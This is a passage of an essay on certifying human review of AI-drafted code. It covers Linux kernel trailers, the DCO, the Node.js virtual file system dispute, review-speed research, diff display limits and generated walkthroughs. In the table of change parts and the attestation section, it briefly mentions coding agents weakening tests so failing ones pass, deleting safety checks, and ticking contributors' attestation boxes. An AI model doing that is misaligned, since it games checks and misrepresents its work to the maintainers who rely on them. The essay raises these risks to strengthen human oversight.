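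Reviewed-by involves the most work. Anyone who offers it agrees to the Reviewer's Statement of Oversight, which has four parts. The reviewer certifies that they have carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is appropriate and ready for the kernel. They have told the submitter about any problems or questions and are satisfied with the response. They believe that the change is worth making and that the patch has no known issues serious enough to keep it out of the kernel. They don't guarantee that it will work.

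Acked-by records approval, often from the maintainer of the affected code when that maintainer neither wrote nor forwarded the patch. It may cover only part of the patch. If a patch changes both networking and memory management code, an Acked-by from the networking maintainer usually covers only the networking code. Acked-by is also less formal than Signed-off-by, so someone merging a patch may turn another developer's "looks good to me" into an Acked-by line.

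Tested-by records that the named person successfully tested the patch in some environment. It doesn't mean that the person looked at the code. In the 2007 discussion, Jeremy Fitzhardinge ranked it above Acked-by because it was empirical, while someone offering an Acked-by "may not have read beyond the changelog". The current documentation is stricter and describes Acked-by as a record that the person has at least reviewed the patch, though it is hard to know how closely everyone follows this.

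| Trailer | What the person states | How much of the patch it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They have the right to submit or pass on the code | All of it, for licensing only |
| Acked-by | They have reviewed and accept the patch | Sometimes only the part in their area |
| Tested-by | The patch worked when they tried it | Whatever the test exercised |
| Reviewed-by | They carried out a technical review and think the patch should go in | The patch as a whole |

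Even a reviewer who adds a Reviewed-by trailer does not claim to have read every line. The term "technical review" leaves the method to the reviewer, and according to the documentation, the trailer counts for more when it comes from people known to be thorough.

If a patch changes substantially between versions, earlier Reviewed-by and Tested-by trailers may no longer apply, and the author should remove them. This rule will probably matter more with agents, because an agent may rewrite a function in response to a review comment that a person would tend to address by editing a few lines. A trailer copied from the previous version would then be attached to code that the reviewer never saw.

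The kernel requires contributors to review all AI-generated code, but it still has no trailer or other standard way for them to state that they have done so. The Reviewer's Statement assumes that the reviewer and the submitter are different people, since the reviewer has to be satisfied with the submitter's answers. Contributors who want to certify their own review have to write their own statement, as one did in a large pull request to Node.js.

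### The Node.js dispute

Many companies use Node.js to run JavaScript on their servers. Matteo Collina, a long-time contributor and member of its Technical Steering Committee, spent part of Christmas 2025 building a virtual file system for it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A virtual file system lets a program treat data in memory as files on disk, which is useful for testing and for packing an application into a single file. Platformatic's *Why Node.js needs a virtual file system* explains that existing libraries could imitate Node.js's file functions but not the part that loads modules, so code that imported a file bypassed those libraries.

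Collina opened the pull request, *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026), on 22 January. It eventually came to almost 19,000 lines across about 80 files. In the description, Collina disclosed using "a significant amount of Claude Code tokens" and attested, "I've reviewed all changes myself."

Collina later described the division of labour in *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026). The agent did the repetitive work, such as implementing every file-system method, setting up tests and generating documentation. Collina focused on the architecture and API design, fixed problems the agent had introduced, and checked every line.

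Fedor Indutny, another Node.js collaborator, objected on the basis of the DCO. The model might have learned from unlicensed or incompatibly licensed code, and research had shown that models sometimes reproduce their training data. Indutny argued that a contributor therefore couldn't confidently certify the output, and that the burden of proof was on the submitter. He answered the claim that AI is just a tool by comparing it to the command for copying files, which is also just a tool. Nobody would accept GPL-licensed code into a project with an incompatible licence because someone had used that command to copy it.

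Indutny also started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which appeared on Change.org on 20 March. It asked the steering committee to vote against AI-assisted development and refuse LLM-generated rewrites of the core. By then the OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js, had rejected the DCO objection, which the petition described as only a small part of the issue. The petition raised three other objections: AI companies had trained their models on unethically sourced material, relying on LLMs could weaken contributors' understanding of the core, and reviewers should be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription.

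Collina's attestation addresses hardly any of these objections. Reading every line might reduce the worry about understanding, at least for one contributor, but it can't change what a company trained its model on or what a subscription costs. It also doesn't answer the DCO objection, because a copied file is still copied even if the contributor reads it carefully.

The OpenJS Foundation's executive director, Robin Ginn, replied on the pull request. As quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Ginn had checked with the legal team, and the foundation was "fine with the DCO on AI-assisted contributions". On 27 March the foundation's board adopted the *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Anyone who submits code to a project the foundation hosts agrees to the policy, whether or not that project uses the DCO. Under the policy, only humans may certify a DCO, and submitters must review AI-generated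 code, comply with licences, sign where required and take responsibility for the submission.

The policy assigns responsibility but does not explain why signing is legally sound. It closely resembles the kernel's rules, but the kernel requires review of "all AI-generated code", while the foundation's version omits "all". The omission may be an editing accident, but it could make it easier for a contributor who had read only half of a large change to claim to have followed the policy.

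Collina counted the kernel developers, Red Hat and the OpenJS Foundation as three independent organisations that had reached the same answer. But much of the OpenJS policy's wording matches the kernel's, so those two were not very independent of each other. Collina's essay closes by describing the DCO as designed to enforce the role of the person who "understands, reviews, and takes responsibility for" the code. An earlier passage more accurately says that the DCO concerns whether the contributor has the right to submit the code.

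Node.js had meanwhile begun work on its own guidelines. On 4 March, after a committee meeting, Rafael Gonzaga opened a pull request called *doc: create ai-guidelines and include to CONTRIBUTING* (2026). The proposed text would allow AI assistance but forbid automated tools from opening pull requests without the project's prior approval. Contributors would have to get to know the relevant code first and check a model's descriptions of Node.js against the source.

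Collina expected the matter to go to a vote, but the two sets of committee minutes from May record none. On 6 May, according to minutes from Node.js (2026), Gonzaga reported that only one person had approved the guidelines since the latest changes, and Collina suggested asking whether Indutny still objected. On 27 May, according to that meeting's minutes (Node.js, 2026), Gonzaga noted that nobody had communicated for two weeks, so the committee could consider the objections dismissed. In early July the guidelines were still an open pull request, and only the foundation's text had been adopted.

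At the 6 May meeting, Collina said that the virtual file system work had been split into a smaller pull request, which would wait for the AI policy. It evidently went in before the guidelines were merged. *Major crypto, streams, and new VFS work* (2026), a summary of changes to Node.js, records that the minimal version landed in May. It reached users on 24 June in Node.js 26.4.0, along with a second change that extended it (du Hamel, *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)*, 2026). The original pull request, with 133 commits, was still open in early July. The Node.js documentation page *Virtual File System* labels the module experimental.

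Review of the original pull request also found faults that Collina's attestation could not have ruled out. A follow-up list, Node.js' *Code Review*, covers security, correctness bugs, Windows paths and gaps in the tests. One problem, which it rates critical, is that the new code intercepted file operations before Node.js checked whether the program had permission to perform them. An expert can read every line and still miss a fault that depends on the order in which two parts of a system run, so this is no evidence that Collina's statement was false. But a reviewer who had relied on the statement would have missed the fault too.

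### Can anyone certify AI output?

Other projects had raised the Node.js objection earlier. The analyst firm RedMonk compared open source AI policies and found that the DCO was emerging as the primary legal mechanism, naming the Linux Foundation and QEMU as examples. But the Linux kernel and QEMU drew opposite conclusions from the DCO's text.

QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, banned AI-generated code in June 2025. The project argued that contributors must know the copyright and licence status of their code to satisfy the DCO, that this status was legally unsettled for model output, and that nobody could say how such output would meet clause (b) or (c). NetBSD, an operating system, had taken a slightly softer position in 2024. It presumed LLM-generated code to be "tainted", so developers needed written approval from the core team before committing it. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned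 AI-assisted contributions the same year over copyright, quality and ethics.

According to a summary in Adventures in Nodeland, Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, and one of its lawyers, Richard Fontana, argued that nobody has ever interpreted the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. Developers routinely sign off on boilerplate and other material too ordinary for copyright. On this view, the DCO establishes responsibility, and AI-assisted contributions can be compatible with it if there is disclosure and human oversight.

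This is a good reply to anyone who thinks clause (a) requires the contributor to have written everything. The clause allows for creation "in part", and clauses (b) and (c) exist for code that other people wrote. But it doesn't address QEMU's concern about whether the contributor has the right to submit the code. A function that isn't the contributor's own creative expression is harmless if it is boilerplate, but not if it is someone else's creative expression.

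Red Hat's second argument does address the risk of copying. Companies that used open source software worried for years about "laundered" code, meaning contributions that hid copyrighted material. Those fears proved mostly unfounded, so the similar risk from AI should be manageable. The history is reassuring up to a point. A person who pastes in someone else's code usually knows it, and might be put off by having to sign a false statement under their own name. But a contributor whose model has reproduced a protected function may have no idea, so the signature can't deter them. Still, under clause (b) of the DCO, contributors certify only to the best of their knowledge, and projects have accepted that limit for two decades.

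The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much unknown risk a project should accept. One project can reasonably decide that it can't afford a lawsuit and doesn't need AI-drafted code. Another can decide that copying is rare and that it would remove any offending code. The DCO's wording doesn't settle the choice, so the kernel and QEMU can both use it despite choosing differently.

Bans on AI-drafted code are hard to enforce, as is the DCO. Springer, in *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, argued that rejecting AI contributions to Node.js was unrealistic, partly because maintainers have little reliable way to check where code came from. Under the DCO, maintainers don't investigate whether a contributor's employer owns the code or whether a helper function came from a textbook. They accept a signed statement and act if it proves false. A ban similarly keeps out AI-drafted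 code from people who follow rules and gives the project grounds to remove the rest when it is discovered.

### Could reading settle where code came from?

Reading the diff can occasionally expose a copying problem. A contributor might find another project's copyright notice in a comment, a variable name that makes sense only in some other program, or a long, unusual algorithm that wasn't mentioned in the prompt. These are good reasons to stop and search for the source.

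But finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the code wasn't copied. A reader can recognise a copied function only if they know the original, and nobody knows more than a tiny fraction of all published code. Models can also reproduce the substance of a work without its comments and names. Rereading the diff doesn't help, because it doesn't show where the code came from.

Finding an identical function elsewhere does not always show that code was copied, because two programmers can independently write the same short sorting routine. Copyright depends partly on how a work came about, and the finished text is only evidence of that. This history is harder to establish for a model's output because the contributor generally can't inspect the training data or trace the output back to it.

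Other measures are better suited to this problem. A project could run a tool that searches for matches with known code, although the tool would find only works in its database and might miss paraphrases. The project could favour models trained on suitably licensed material, which OpenInfra encourages but does not require. It could also keep AI contributions small and routine, since a model has little opportunity to reproduce anyone's creative work in a ten-line bug fix that follows the surrounding code. Collina's 19,000 lines allowed much more opportunity for this, regardless of how carefully Collina read them.

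Projects concerned about both the provenance of AI-drafted code and whether contributors have read it therefore need a separate rule for each, because a rule for one does little to address the other.

### Tick boxes and pledges

Since nobody may alter the DCO, a project that wants contributors to certify that they have read their code has to ask for a separate statement. The easiest place for it is the pull request template, the text that GitHub inserts in the description for the contributor to fill in. It can include a tick box beside a statement such as "I have read every changed line" or "I understand this code and can explain it".

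*Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes a session on AI contributions in London in April, where Node.js contributors discussed something similar. They considered having the person who submits the code pledge to take full responsibility for its quality, security and integration, which would cover much of what the DCO leaves out. They also considered requiring short design documents and a maintainer's explicit agreement before anyone opens a large pull request. Those requirements seem more useful for a change like Collina's, because a maintainer could object to the size or the design before there were 19,000 lines to review.

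What a contributor certifies depends on the wording of the statement. XBR's *AI Contributors Policy* has contributors warrant that they are the author and that the final work is a product of their own skill, judgment and creative labour. Someone who read an agent's entire diff and found nothing to change could truthfully tick "I have read every line" but would struggle to give XBR's warranty. "Reviewed" is vaguer than either, since it could mean a close reading or a quick look for anything odd. Collina raised the same problem for AI-assisted contributions in general, writing that "I reviewed it" was not enough and that the community had to agree on what human review means.

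A tick box puts the rule in front of contributors just before they submit, which helps newcomers who have never opened the contribution guidelines. It also makes the contributor's claim explicit, so a maintainer who finds an agent's leftover notes in a file can close the pull request because the contributor made a false statement, without having to argue about whether AI was involved.

Requiring contributors to tick a box confirming that they have read their whole change probably helps mainly by prompting some of them to read it. A reviewer learns very little from the tick itself. Suppose 60 of every 100 contributors would read their whole change anyway, the box prompts another 10 to do so, and the remaining 30 tick it without reading. The project gains 10 better-prepared contributions, but the reviewer sees 100 identical ticks and can't tell which 30 are false.

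An agent that opens a pull request can also fill in the template, including its checkboxes. The kernel's ban on agents adding Signed-off-by could be extended to attestations, but reviewers can't tell from a ticked box whether a person or an agent ticked it. Even when the contributor ticks the box honestly, the statement covers only their effort, not their ability. For example, the newcomer whose LLVM patch drew more than 100 comments could have truthfully ticked a box saying they had read the code.

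## What reviewing the full change includes

The full change is everything the merge would alter in the project, including parts that few people think of as code. Two contributors who write "I have read every changed line" could mean different things. One might skip the lock file, or a test the agent deleted, and sincerely believe they had read everything that mattered.

| Part of the change | Why a reviewer needs to see it |
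|---|---|
| Added and altered lines | They contain the new behaviour |
| Deleted lines | A deleted safety check leaves no trace in the finished file |
| Tests | An agent can get a failing test to pass by weakening it |
| Configuration and build scripts | They can change permissions or run commands on other people's machines |
| Dependency and lock files | One line can bring in thousands of lines of someone else's code |
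| Generated files | They may not match what the generator would produce |
| Binaries | Nobody can read them, but the program may run them |
| Commit message | Later developers will rely on it to explain the code |

People who prompt an agent may not know that it deleted something or edited a build script, as they usually would if they had written the change by hand. The less obvious parts of the diff therefore need more attention than they used to.

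The full change does not include the unchanged code around it or the source code of any library it upgrades. A reviewer may well need to read some of both for context.

### Coverage, depth and context

A rule that requires "review" could refer to how much of the change the reviewer looks at (coverage), how carefully they look (depth), or what they know about the surrounding code (context).

An AI-drafted fix for a memory leak in a network driver might add one line that frees a buffer when device setup fails. A contributor who reads that line has covered the diff. Reading it in depth means working through each way setup can fail and checking that the buffer exists in every case. But the function that calls the changed one might already free the same buffer after a failure, in which case the fix would replace a leak with a crash. The contributor can't discover this from the diff alone, because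 it doesn't show the calling function.

Reviewers can misjudge how closely they have read code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for the most complex one. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Yet their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which the researchers took to mean that they were scanning it no more closely. The study didn't assess how many of the faults planted in the code participants found, so the extra time may have helped in a way that eye movements don't capture.

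*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) found that more effective programmers tended to look at fewer elements of the code, with a correlation of -0.35. Those programmers were trying to understand code, not to approve a change, and skipping lines is riskier when an agent may have put something unexpected in one that looks routine. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises earlier eye-tracking research suggesting that reviewers first skim all the changed lines and then concentrate on particular parts. This seems a sensible way to follow a rule like LLVM's, because reviewers look at every changed line and read closely where needed.

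Context is often the hardest of the three to get. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) calls it reviewers' primary challenge, since they often don't know why a change was made or how the surrounding system behaves. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) describes how AI made this worse at Salesforce. AI-generated pull requests often touched server logic, configuration, tests and the user interface all at once, and reviewers had to work out the purpose from disconnected fragments.

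### What review tools leave out

A contributor can scroll through an entire pull request and still miss part of the change, because review sites limit how much they display. GitHub automatically loads up to 400 lines of each file's diff. It limits the whole diff to 20,000 lines and 300 files, and shows nothing beyond that. GitHub (2025) raised the file limit to 1,000 in a preview of a new page for reading changes. The page also began showing very large pull requests one file at a time, and it became the default in January 2026.

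Other sites have their own limits. According to GitLab's *Diff limits administration*, GitLab collapses a diff once it reaches 10% of the maximum size. Above the maximum, it marks the diff "Too large", and the diff can't be expanded on the site. Bitbucket's maximum is 8,000 changed lines and 200 files, according to Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. The Node.js pull request, at almost 19,000 lines, would be more than twice Bitbucket's line limit.

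Projects also choose to hide files. On GitHub, a maintainer can mark files as generated in `.gitattributes`, which hides them from the displayed diff by default. Most reviewers are glad of this. One user asked for the same feature in GitLab's *Minimize diffs of files matching `linguist-generated` in .gitattributes* because they were tired of looking at massive lock files. But a one-line edit to `.gitattributes` can affect what later reviewers see, so it deserves careful review. Contributors can avoid the websites' limits by running `git diff` locally, although for most binary files it will show only that they differ.

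Reviewers can also miss lines that were added after they approved. If a maintainer approves a pull request on Monday and the agent pushes another commit on Tuesday, the approval may still be on the page when someone merges it on Wednesday. Approval counts don't reveal this. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, counts an approval by someone other than the author on any version of the pull request before the merge. The records couldn't show whether the startup's two engineers had read every changed line, so the researchers had to ask them. A project can have its review site cancel approvals whenever the code changes. The reviewer then needs to read only what changed since the approved version, provided they read that version.

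A similar problem affects changes made up of several commits. Reviewers usually read only the net difference between the start and the end. Suppose an agent puts a password in one commit and removes it in the next. The net diff contains no password, but an ordinary merge adds both commits to the project's permanent history, where anyone can find it. Projects can prevent this by combining ("squashing") the commits into one that contains only the reviewed difference. Kernel maintainers instead address the problem by reading each patch in a series separately.

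### What two security standards require

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for protecting software from tampering. *Source*, its rules for managing source code, has four levels, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch. Reviewers must get "a clear representation of the result of accepting the proposed change", which for plain text means a readable diff. The system "should" also help people interpret changes to other files, such as images and binaries, but this isn't required. The approval must apply to the final version, so any edits made during review need review too.

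Organisations can add stricter controls. One of SLSA's examples requires a "full, meaningful content diff" rather than just a notice that a file has changed. This is the closest either standard comes to defining the full change, but it is optional and governs only what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who approves a perfect diff after ten seconds has broken no explicit rule about coverage, though SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

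SLSA's source rules don't mention AI-drafted code, but they define a trusted person as a human, so an agent can't be one of the two people required for two-party review. A trusted person who uploads an agent's code counts as one of them, even if they haven't read it, so only one other person has to review the change. Organisations may also exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, from two-party review. A coding agent would fit that exemption badly, because the definition requires that nobody can influence the robot unilaterally, and anyone who writes an agent's prompt can influence what it does.

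The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires organisations that handle payment card data to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, the reviewer must be someone "other than the originating code author" who knows about secure coding and review techniques, and management must approve the change before release.

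PCI DSS doesn't specify how much of a change the reviewer must read. Its guidance says that review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code. It also suggests looking for undocumented features such as backdoors, which is hard to do properly by reading only a sample of the change. The code review clauses don't mention AI, so they leave unclear whether the "originating code author" is the agent or the developer who prompted it. A company would be wiser to choose the developer, since the clause is meant to have someone else review the code.

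### How fast people can review code

The most familiar figures on reviewing speed come from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco used, described the study in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. In it, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines or when they went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear recommended reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes.

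The evidence for these numbers is weaker than their popularity suggests. The study measured review quality by defects found per line, which works only if large and small changes contain defects at similar rates. A large change with a lot of boilerplate may have fewer per line. Reviewers also have to stop to write up the defects they find, so slow reviews would contain more recorded defects even if speed made no difference. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each, so either Cisco's developers often exceeded the recommended size or some of the reviews were enormous.

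Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, have better evidence for the effect of review speed because they controlled for developers' ability and other factors. They used data on several hundred programs from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own work. Reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective, which they defined as finding more than half of the defects in the code. Someone reading an agent's code for the first time might do worse, since these developers already knew the code they were reviewing.

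Security audits are even slower. *Bugdar* (2025) describes one in which two engineers spent ten days reviewing 10,000 lines of code for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and still missed some vulnerabilities. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 62.5 lines per person-hour.

Here is how long one person would need for a change of 19,000 lines, the approximate size of the Node.js pull request:

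| Lines an hour | Source of the rate | Hours for 19,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Cisco study, fastest recommended | 38 |
| 300 | Cisco study, more cautious | 63 |
| 200 | Developers reviewing their own programs | 95 |
| 62.5 | Security audit | 304 |

Even at the fastest rate, the review takes a full working week, or 26 sessions of 90 minutes. The estimate leaves out reading the surrounding code, running the program, discussing problems, and rereading everything after the agent revises it. But documentation and repetitive tests go faster than intricate logic, and someone who planned the design will follow the code more easily than a stranger. For code at the core of a widely used system, I expect the omissions to matter more.

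In practice, reviewers don't slow down enough for large changes. At Salesforce, code volume rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly grew past 20 files and 1,000 lines, but the time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging with them meaningfully. Their post also promotes the review system Salesforce built in response, but the explanation is plausible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that regular contributors to AI developers' open source repositories submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, so reading all of it at the old speed would take almost three times as long.

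Reviewers' attention also declines within a single change. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 multi-file pull requests in *Does Order Matter?*. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce those odds by about 60%. A file without comments may still have been read carefully, but experimental evidence also suggests that attention declines. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues had 106 participants review code and found that they were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Contributors reviewing an agent's work could compensate by starting their second session with the files at the bottom of the list.

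Even a slow reading of the full change will miss some errors. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over inspection from people, cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic and are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. That research concerned code that a human author had already thought through. When an agent drafts the code, the contributor's self-review may be the first time a person has thought it through, so it could well find more of these errors. The knowledge gained from review also matters more, because the contributor didn't learn the code by writing it.

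### Mechanical and generated changes

Reading every line is a poor way to check some changes. Suppose a contributor renames a function across 400 files. After the first fifty nearly identical edits, most people would stop noticing differences. If a script made the change, the contributor can read the script, run it again on the original code and confirm that the result matches the submitted change exactly. The contributor should read any lines that differ by hand, and also search for places the script missed, such as the old name in a configuration file, because those don't appear in the diff.

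A reviewer can read the script for a bulk rename instead of every changed file only if the script produces the same output every time. If an agent edits 400 files one by one, there is no script to review, and reviewing the prompt isn't enough, because the same prompt may produce different edits on a second run. The contributor should discard those edits and have the agent write a script for the rename. Otherwise, someone has to read all 400 files.

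Reading a regenerated lock file tells the reviewer little about the code it brings in. The file lists the exact version of every package that the project uses, usually with a checksum, a string of characters computed from the package's contents. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* gives the example of a reviewer who sees that a checksum has changed but not the malicious file behind it. It is more useful to list the packages that the change adds, removes or upgrades, check that they come from the expected source, and ask why each one changed. There is no obvious reason for a memory leak fix to upgrade forty packages, for example. Regenerating the file may not reproduce it, because newer package versions may have come out since.

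A machine-translated port, such as a C library that an agent has rewritten in Rust, needs more reading than its line count suggests because the reviewer has to compare every line with the original program. If a conventional translation program had translated the code, reviewers could examine its rules and concentrate on the constructs it handles badly. But an agent may translate the same construct correctly in 99 places and wrongly in the hundredth. Running both versions on the same inputs would help, but it wouldn't replace reading the port.

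Suppose an agent has written 500 short tests totaling 5,000 lines. Reading them all at the Cisco rates would take 10 to 17 hours, so a contributor might read a random 50. If 25 of the 500 tests check nothing useful, there is about a 93% chance that the sample will include at least one of them, and the contributor will know to look further. If only one test is wrong, the chance of finding it is 10%. The sample will therefore probably reveal a widespread fault but miss a rare one. Missing one bad test may be acceptable for a date formatter, but not if that test was supposed to check that users can't read each other's files. If the 500 tests come from a template and a table of inputs, the contributor can read both in full and regenerate the tests from them.

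Checking a script and reproducing its output counts, for practical purposes, as reviewing the full change, because it accounts for every line. Sampling leaves most lines unexamined, so it isn't a full review, though it may still be the right decision. In either case, the contributor should describe the review accurately, for example "I read the script and reran it with identical results" or "I read 50 of the 500 tests, chosen at random". Neither contributor could honestly tick a box that says "I have read every changed line", although the one who reran the script probably did the better review. Projects that use such a box could add an exception for output that anyone can reproduce.

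### Splitting large changes

The usual advice is to make changes smaller and divide them into commits that each have a single purpose. An agent's rename, its lock file update and its new feature should be three commits, so that a reviewer can check each in the way that suits it. If they are mixed, a reviewer can easily miss a change in behaviour among hundreds of renamed lines. Agents are good at dividing changes this way, and the contributor can easily confirm that the divided version ends with exactly the same files as the original.

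In Rahman, Codabux and Roy's data, files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a bug fix later, and the risk was higher in both very small and very large pull requests. The researchers suggest that tiny changes can leave reviewers without enough context. Their measure is crude because it relies on words such as "bug" and "fix" in later commit messages, and small pull requests may often involve code that already had problems. Still, the explanation fits older advice in Atlassian's *Get started with Bitbucket Cloud* to make a pull request small enough to review but large enough to provide context.

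Some features are hard to split. A new file system or a change of database may do nothing useful until most of it is in place, and ten sensible-looking pieces can add up to a bad design that no reviewer saw whole. These are fair objections to splitting a change, but people probably raise them too early. The Node.js virtual file system looked indivisible, yet its developers merged a minimal version first. When a feature really can't be split, reviewers can at least agree on the design beforehand and read the code in stages.

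Splitting a 19,000-line change into nineteen changes of 1,000 lines doesn't reduce the total reading time either, and may increase it, because reviewers have to recall the context each time. But they can spread the reading over several weeks or several people, and if the third change reveals a design mistake, nobody has to read the remaining sixteen.

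## Whether reading a summary or walkthrough counts as review

Reading a 19,000-line change carefully takes a week or more, while a model can write a one-page account of it almost at once. A contributor can use that account in three ways:

- for orientation, reading it before the diff
- as a reading order, following it through the diff in a sensible sequence that still shows every altered line
- as a replacement, reading it and leaving the diff closed

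Hardly anyone objects to orientation or to a better reading order. The dispute is over replacement.

A summary or walkthrough helps orient reviewers, because a diff shows what changed but not how the changes fit together. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of the orders in which people review files on GitHub, found that no single order dominates. It recommends a short summary of each file's changes so that reviewers can see the overall structure and decide what to read first.

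A deliberate reading order is useful because the default one is arbitrary. GitHub and Gerrit, another review tool, list changed files alphabetically, so a reviewer may see calls to a new function long before its definition. When Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. Their project data modestly supports this worry, as the share of files linked to a later bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. But the directories that sort last may simply contain buggier code. *CG-Diff* (2026) instead organises changes around the call graph, a map of which functions call which, whereas earlier tools displayed that graph beside an ordinary list of files.

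A program can check that a reading order is complete by confirming that every line of the diff appears in it, but there is no comparably simple way to check that a paragraph of prose covers the whole diff.

### The older structured walkthrough

The phrase "structured walkthrough", which Edward Yourdon's book *Structured Walkthroughs* helped popularise in the 1970s, used to mean something more demanding than reading a generated account. In the definition used by IEEE, the engineers' professional body, a designer or programmer leads colleagues through a piece of documentation or code while they ask questions and point out possible errors.

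The U.S. Department of Energy's *Structured Walkthrough (SWT) Process Guide* (2002) sets out the procedure for a walkthrough. The author finishes a segment small enough to review in under two hours. At least two days before the meeting, a presenter sends the reviewers the work itself, with support materials such as flow charts that show how the segment fits into the whole. Reviewers mark errors on their copies and note how long they spent. At the meeting, the presenter gives a brief overview and then goes through the work, while the author answers questions and a scribe records the errors. The reviewers then accept the work, ask for revisions, or ask for revisions and a second walkthrough.

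The overview and flow charts were for orientation, and the presenter suggested a reading order. These aids did not replace reading the work itself, since every reviewer had a copy and was supposed to read it before arriving. A contributor who reads a generated walkthrough without reading the diff is in roughly the same position as a reviewer who received only the flow charts.

Still, the old walkthrough did not guarantee that anyone examined each line. IEEE's *Software reviews* describes an IEEE 1028 walkthrough as an author-led session, mainly for teaching and sharing knowledge, that finds defects through discussion instead of line-by-line examination. Inspections were more formal and a separate category from walkthroughs. IEEE's *Superseded Standard* page lists both among the five types of review and audit in the standard's 2008 edition. IEEE has since retired that edition because nobody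 revised it within ten years.

IEEE arguably counted a walkthrough as a review without requiring anyone to read every line, but the code's author attended and could answer for the code. When an agent drafts the change, the contributor is supposed to answer for it, and can't if they have read only a walkthrough of it.

### What present tools show

CodeRabbit, an AI review service, posts a "walkthrough" comment at the top of the discussion on each pull request it reviews. According to CodeRabbit's *PR Walkthroughs*, the comment includes a table describing the changed files in plain language, diagrams of how components interact, and a score from 1 to 5 for the effort of reviewing the change. Related files share a row, so a change to one source file and 27 translation files takes up two rows. The walkthrough helps orient a reviewer, but someone who read nothing else would miss an odd edit in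 one of the translation files.

Xu (2026), in *How CodeRabbit Review reads a PR*, describes a newer CodeRabbit interface that gives reviewers a reading order by grouping related blocks of code into layers and sorting the layers by dependency. For a feature that needs a database change, the reader might start with the database's structure, then read the logic that relies on it, the code that calls that logic, and finally the user interface and the tests. Each layer has summaries tied to specific ranges of lines, and the reader can go to those lines at any point. Xu concedes that a layered walkthrough with the wrong grouping can be worse than a flat diff, because reviewers have to reconcile the explanation with the code.

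Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, makes it easier to read a summary instead of the diff. Bernstein's *Abstracted code review* describes pull requests that give one to three bullet points per file on what changed and why, plus pseudocode (an informal outline of the code) for the more complicated functions. Readers have to unfold the diff to see it. When a change touches more than 50 files, Bernstein writes only a top-level summary, so changes that touch the most files are described in the least detail. The documentation warns that the summary does not prove that the pseudocode matches the code, and Bernstein still runs its separate review step.

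Meta has gone further and built a way to merge some changes on the strength of such an account. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system called ARCTIC, which gives the author of an AI-generated change three main aids:

- a summary of what the developer wanted, drawn mainly from the conversation with the agent
- a "drift" score from 0 to 100 for how far the code departs from that intent
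- a short ranked list of the regions that most need a person's attention

A mock-up of the interface shows these panels for a fictional 892-line change that adds retry logic, with the ordinary diff further down for anyone who wants it. If the drift is low and the list is empty, the author can attest that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague's review.

The same product can support any of the three uses. Reviewers use the bullet points in a Bernstein pull request for orientation if they go on to unfold and read every diff. Someone who reads only CodeRabbit's layer summaries is using them as a replacement for reading the code, even though the changed lines are one click away.

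### What the policies imply for someone who read only a walkthrough

LLVM's rule that contributors "read and review all" generated code or text is the hardest to reconcile with reading a summary or walkthrough instead of the code. The policy doesn't mention summaries, but it's safe to infer that reading one isn't enough, since a person who has read a description of the code hasn't read the code. If the contributor also posts the generated walkthrough as the pull request's description, they have to read and review that too, because it is LLM-generated text. In practice this means comparing it with the diff.

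LLVM recommends that contributors write their own descriptions so that they review and understand the change, but someone who paraphrased a walkthrough would have a description without having done either. The policy also forbids review tools that publish comments without human review, so a walkthrough that CodeRabbit posted on its own would probably violate the policy. A contributor could still run an opt-in tool and check the output before sharing it.

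The Linux kernel's rules leave slightly more room for argument. The rule on AI-generated code in the kernel documentation mentions reviewing but not reading, so a contributor might claim that going through a complete walkthrough counts as reviewing all the code. But the kernel documentation on tool-generated content also says contributors should be able to defend everything they submit, and they can't defend a line that the walkthrough left out, since they don't know it exists. Here too, the conclusion is an inference from general wording.

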